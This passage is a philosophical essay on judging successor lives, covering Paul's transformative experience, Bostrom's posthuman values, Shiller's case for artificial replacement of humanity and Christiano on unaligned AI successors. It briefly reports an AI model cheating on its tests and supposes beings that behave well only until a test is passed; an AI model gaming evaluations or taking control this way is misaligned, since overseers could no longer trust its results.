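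Majority voting can also fail to pick a best life when there are more than two to compare. Suppose three judges have each lived as a human, a machine and a mixture of the two. One ranks them human, machine, mixture. Another ranks them machine, mixture, human, and the last ranks them mixture, human, machine. Two of the three prefer human to machine, two prefer machine to mixture, and two prefer mixture to human, so no life wins against both of the others.

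### The vampire's offer

Mill's judges compare two lives after experiencing both. The philosopher L. A. Paul asks how someone should choose beforehand. In Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Dracula gives you one chance to become a vampire. A friend who has already accepted says he is sure you will be very happy, but that you have to become a vampire to understand why.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it is new to you and you can learn what it is like only by having it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes something central about what you care about. Becoming a vampire is both, and she thinks having a first child often is too.

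*Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) also gives a smaller example that involves only the new knowledge. You are ordering breakfast in Thailand and can have pineapple, which you like, or durian, which you have never tasted. Some people call durian the king of fruits, and others find it repulsive. You can't choose based on which taste you prefer, because you don't know what durian tastes like.

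The difficulty concerns a standard rule for rational choice. As *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) sets it out, the value of an act A is

V(A) = the sum, over every possible state of the world S, of p(S) × U(A, S).

Here p(S) is how likely you think S is, and U(A, S) is how good the outcome would be for you if you did A in state S. The rule is to choose an act with the highest value. Paul argues that if you care what the outcome will be like but can't know this, U is undefined. Thinking harder won't help, because the missing information comes only from the experience.

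Paul is right that you can't work out how much you will like a new experience by imagining it, but you can sometimes estimate this from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Suppose half of them rate durian 9 out of 10 and half rate it 2. Its expected rating is 5.5, so if you give pineapple a 6, pineapple is the better choice. Paul objects that such figures don't capture the particular character of an experience. That is true, but a diner who only wants to enjoy breakfast doesn't need to know what durian tastes like.

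That estimate is much harder to make for the vampire. Paul points out that vampires have a reputation for dishonesty, and that Dracula's kiss may distort what they want. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a vampire's life is better than yours. If it is better, 95 per cent of vampires will praise it. If it is worse, the bite still makes 90 per cent of them praise it. After your friend praises it, the chance that it is better rises only to

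(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

If only 20 per cent of vampires would praise a worse life, the chance would rise to about 83 per cent. So before relying on a successor's satisfaction, a predecessor needs to know whether the change would have produced that satisfaction even if the new life were worse.

Even honest testimony doesn't settle whose preferences should count. In her 2014 talk, Paul describes a woman who is happy without children and doesn't want any, though all the evidence indicates she would love being a parent once she was one. Say she now rates her present life 8 and parenthood 3, but as a parent would rate parenthood 9. Her present preferences favour staying as she is, while her future ones favour having a child. Paul thinks following the future preferences would mean giving up her present self for a different one, and finds it troubling if rationality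 requires this.

Gandhi had a stronger reason to reject his pill, because it would have turned him into someone who kills people. The woman's change need not harm anyone, so she has less reason to insist on her present values. But her 8 and her 9 come from selves who care about different things, so a point may not mean the same to both.

In her book, Paul suggests basing the choice on whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. This is reasonable for someone curious about parenthood and ready to look after a child, but it would be a poor reason to change a whole species, because most of the people affected might not share that curiosity.

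### Values we may already have

In "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom suggests that a posthuman life, one with abilities far beyond any human's, might appeal to the values people have now. He relies on a 1989 theory by the philosopher David Lewis. In Bostrom's summary, your values are exactly the things you would want to want if you were fully acquainted with them and thinking about them as clearly as possible. Wanting to want something differs from wanting it, since a smoker may want a cigarette and wish she didn't.

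Bostrom's argument has four steps:

1. Your values depend on what you would want to want under these ideal conditions, which may differ from what you want now.
2. People may lack the senses or mental abilities they would need to become acquainted with some goods.
3. With those abilities, they might want to want these goods.
4. Such goods may therefore be among their values already, although they can't yet appreciate them.

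In *Human Genetic Enhancements*, Bostrom imagines love that is stronger, purer and more secure than any human has felt. If he is right, someone who seeks a posthuman life could be pursuing their present values, unlike Paul's childless woman, who would have to adopt new ones.

Theories like Lewis's are attractive because information often improves our desires. In Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), a man wants to see somebody hanged until he learns that the person is the defence attorney, not the accused. In Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together.

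But these people only have to learn a fact, and they would be much the same afterwards, whereas becoming acquainted with posthuman love might require a new brain. Bostrom also concludes only that such values *may* exist. A new capacity could equally reveal a kind of misery that no human has felt, and we can't tell from Lewis's theory which to expect.

Transhumanists favour such enhancement. Rubin (2009), a critic of the movement, warns that the familiar aims they appeal to could change their meaning in ways we can't now understand. A posthuman might use the word "love" for something we would not recognise as love. Bostrom's argument would then give people no reason to expect more of what they now care about.

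### The adviser who has lived every life

Lewis's theory is one of several informed-preference theories, which define what is good for you as what a better-informed version of you would want. Norlin (1995) calls this version the "Ideal Advisor" in a review of a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati. Rosati and another philosopher, David Sobel, doubted that such an adviser could determine what is good for you.

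*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) begins with people choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Each choice would make them different people, with different loves and hates, and Rosati asks how they can compare these. An adviser who had fully grasped every option might have changed so much that its wishes had no authority over the person it was advising. If a shy librarian's adviser has fully grasped the lives of generals and rock stars, the librarian can reasonably ask why its tastes should decide what is good for her.

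Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* describes another objection from Rosati, that these theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. The librarian might admire courage and want to become braver. Beaulieu replies that a theory can count such ideals among her motives. This reply seems right for courage, which she has seen in other people, but it helps less with posthuman goods, because nobody has yet had a chance to admire them.

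Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable because some lives depend on not knowing others. To know from the inside what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never seriously considered another way of life, the adviser must not remember being a film director. But it has to remember both lives to compare them.

Sobel considered an adviser that lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all its memories at the end. But the adviser would then look back on the farmer's contentment with a director's knowledge, and might value it quite differently than the farmer did. In a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel says that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

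In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, your good is what your informed self would want your ordinary self to want. This avoids some problems, since an informed self who loves opera can still recommend folk songs to an ordinary self who hates it. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that this adviser can't reasonably want you to want something that you have no rational way of coming to want, so its recommendations are limited by what it could reliably tell you. If he is right, a posthuman good that nobody could explain to you might not be part of your good now, which would contradict Bostrom.

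Rosati and Sobel have a strong case against a single ranking of every possible life, but their objections are much weaker against small comparisons. Someone who has lived in Paris and then Rome can usually say which suited her better, because living in Rome didn't make her forget Paris or stop caring about what she had cared about there.

### Agar's case for staying human

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond what is now possible. He accepts moderate improvements but thinks people have good reason to refuse such large changes. He argues that the value of some experiences depends on what species you belong to, so a human may be right not to want a posthuman's life even if the posthuman is right to value it.

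In a later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar adds that people value many activities because they can imagine themselves taking part. A spectator who has run for a bus can imagine a little of what it is like to win a marathon in just over two hours. She would find it much harder to imagine finishing one in ten minutes. The ten-minute run is the greater achievement by the clock, but she may care less about it.

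Bostrom could reply that posthuman goods are already human values if humans would want to want them once acquainted with them. To resist this reply, Agar would have to deny that a person who has become acquainted with these goods is still one of us in the way that matters. That denial is close to Rosati's objection.

Awkwardly, an ape-like ancestor of ours could have used Agar's argument against becoming human. Agar can accept this and say the ancestor would have had good reason to refuse. But then we can't infer from the refusal which life is better. It is also hard to say where moderate enhancement ends, and a series of moderate steps could lead to a radical enhancement, just as Gandhi's small pills added up.

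Agar's argument justifies refusing enhancement for oneself better than it justifies stopping someone else from choosing it. He also worries about harm to others, because enhanced beings might have a higher moral status than ordinary humans, who could then be sacrificed for their benefit.

### Shiller's defence of replacement

A machine that replaces people could have an excellent life without any human getting a share of it. Bostrom's argument concerns what is good for us, so it doesn't apply. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that we should make way for such machines anyway. His argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) runs roughly as follows:

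1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant trait of natural ones, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects, such as cruelty and ageing.
3. If we can make later generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should do so, even if different individuals will then exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and could support better lives if artificial creatures used them instead of people.
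5. Once this is possible, we should therefore let humanity die out and leave our resources to them.

Shiller rules out replacing humanity through force or suicide. Each human generation could instead be smaller than the last, and the final one would have artificial beings for company. He claims that replacement would be the good and decent thing to do, but not that it is a duty.

Shiller supports the third step with the example of global warming. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving our descendants much worse off. This seems wrong even if different people would have been born had we acted otherwise, so that no particular person is worse off. He argues that if we shouldn't choose a worse future for a small gain, we should also choose a better one when it requires a small sacrifice.

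He answers three objections. Some imperfections may make life better, but designers could include those. Medicine might be able to perfect humans instead, but building new creatures would probably still be easier, and they might need less land and energy. Human beings may add valuable diversity, but artificial creatures could vary more than we do, and a small human population could remain.

Shiller's argument relies on standards people already have, not on goods beyond our experience. Illness, ageing and cruelty are bad by those standards, so people can judge a life without them to be better in those respects. It is harder to tell whether anybody would be living that life. Shiller says it is very reasonable to doubt that we could know whether artificial minds exist, but adds that this doesn't affect the moral question.

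Suppose the same resources would produce three times as much well-being in artificial creatures as in the creatures they replace if the artificial ones are conscious, and none if they aren't. Replacement then has the higher expected value if the chance that they are conscious is above one third. But a mistake about their consciousness would apply to every creature of that design, and there might be nobody left to correct it.

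The second step is also optimistic. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests, although OpenAI presumably had not wanted it to. This is weak evidence about future machines, but it suggests that developers can decide to leave out a vice and still fail to do so.

Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. The philosopher G. A. Cohen was more sympathetic to such attachments, arguing that people have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when they could replace it with something more valuable. A father wouldn't exchange his daughter for a happier child, and nobody calls that prejudice. Shiller could answer that his plan takes no existing child from anyone. It would end a species and its shared projects, and it is less clear how strongly people may hold on to those. Cohen's argument at least makes it reasonable to choose to keep humanity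 going.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating artificial offspring could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. That is a reason to create them, but people could do so without dying out.

### Christiano's good successors

The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a less voluntary kind of replacement in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what people want, and asks whether we should ever be happy for an unaligned AI to take control of the universe.

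Christiano counted an AI as a good successor only if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of human extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, the successor must be worth more than 90. He guessed that flourishing unaligned AIs might recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align them, but added that further thought could lower this figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent.

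Christiano warned against confusing an AI's welfare with the value of what it would do. Someone can oppose cruelty to a conscious machine and still refuse to let it govern, just as they can oppose torturing a prisoner without wanting him to be president. Companies might build machines that are very good at attracting sympathy. People who think of AIs as our children imagine them making their own strange art among the stars, but Christiano thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo there, maximising something like profit.

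He still argued that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His example, which he admitted was implausible, was a simulated Earth on which intelligent life evolves. If those beings resembled us as much as another naturally evolved civilisation would, he thought the golden rule gave us some reason to let them take over instead of risking extinction, because we might want other civilisations to do the same for beings like us. To avoid rewarding ruthless beings, the simulation's builders would first test whether the beings would give others the same chance.

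This test has the usual difficulty of judging a successor, because the builders would have to predict what the beings would do with far more power than they had in the simulation. Beings who suspected a test might also behave well only until they had passed it.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that people undervalue unaligned AIs because they picture a machine that wants only paperclips. The objection has some force, since an AI that learned from human writing may be nothing like that machine. But a future can be far more interesting than one full of paperclips and still fall well short of 90.

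An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues for eventually handing over to AIs that think deeply about ethics and act on their conclusions, even where those conclusions differ greatly from current practice. To do that safely, people would need grounds for deferring to the AIs' moral judgment, and such grounds are hard to establish. In an interview for the podcast The Trajectory, Carlsmith instead describes a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation, in which AI helps people think more clearly and does not replace them.

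### Comparisons a predecessor can still make

A predecessor can reject some successors without knowing the best things their lives might contain. If a plan would create billions of beings in constant agony, people can see a strong reason to reject it without understanding posthuman love. They would still have to recognise agony in an unfamiliar mind, which may be difficult. Avoiding suffering also can't be the only aim, because a universe with nobody in it contains no suffering.

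People can also ask whether a successor would keep the goods they already know, such as friendship and curiosity. A life that kept all these goods and added others would probably be better. But new abilities might spoil old pleasures, as the woman's operation may have spoiled single tunes for her.

When the comparison is too uncertain, a predecessor can try to keep its options open. This was Christiano's main reason for preferring an aligned AI even to an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. Suppose that replacing humanity now has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 0, while carrying on as we are is worth 50. Immediate replacement is worth 60 on average. If a delay costs 2 points but reveals which future replacement would bring, waiting is worth

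0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 48 = 78.

If the delay reveals nothing, waiting is worth only 58, and replacing humanity at once looks slightly better. Keeping options open is therefore most valuable when people use the time to learn something. People can't learn what it is like to eat a durian or live as a vampire just by waiting, so somebody has to try it.

A reversible trial would be the best way to compare life with and without a new ability. Volunteers could live with the ability for a year, having first agreed to give it up for at least a month before deciding whether to keep it. They would come closer to being Mill's competent judges than anyone who had lived only one of the two lives. They might remember the year only dimly, but they could still say whether they wanted the ability back.

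No volunteer can find out in this way what it is like to be a machine that was never human. People could instead start with a small number of such machines, live alongside them, and put off any decision about replacement until they had better evidence that the machines were conscious and living well.
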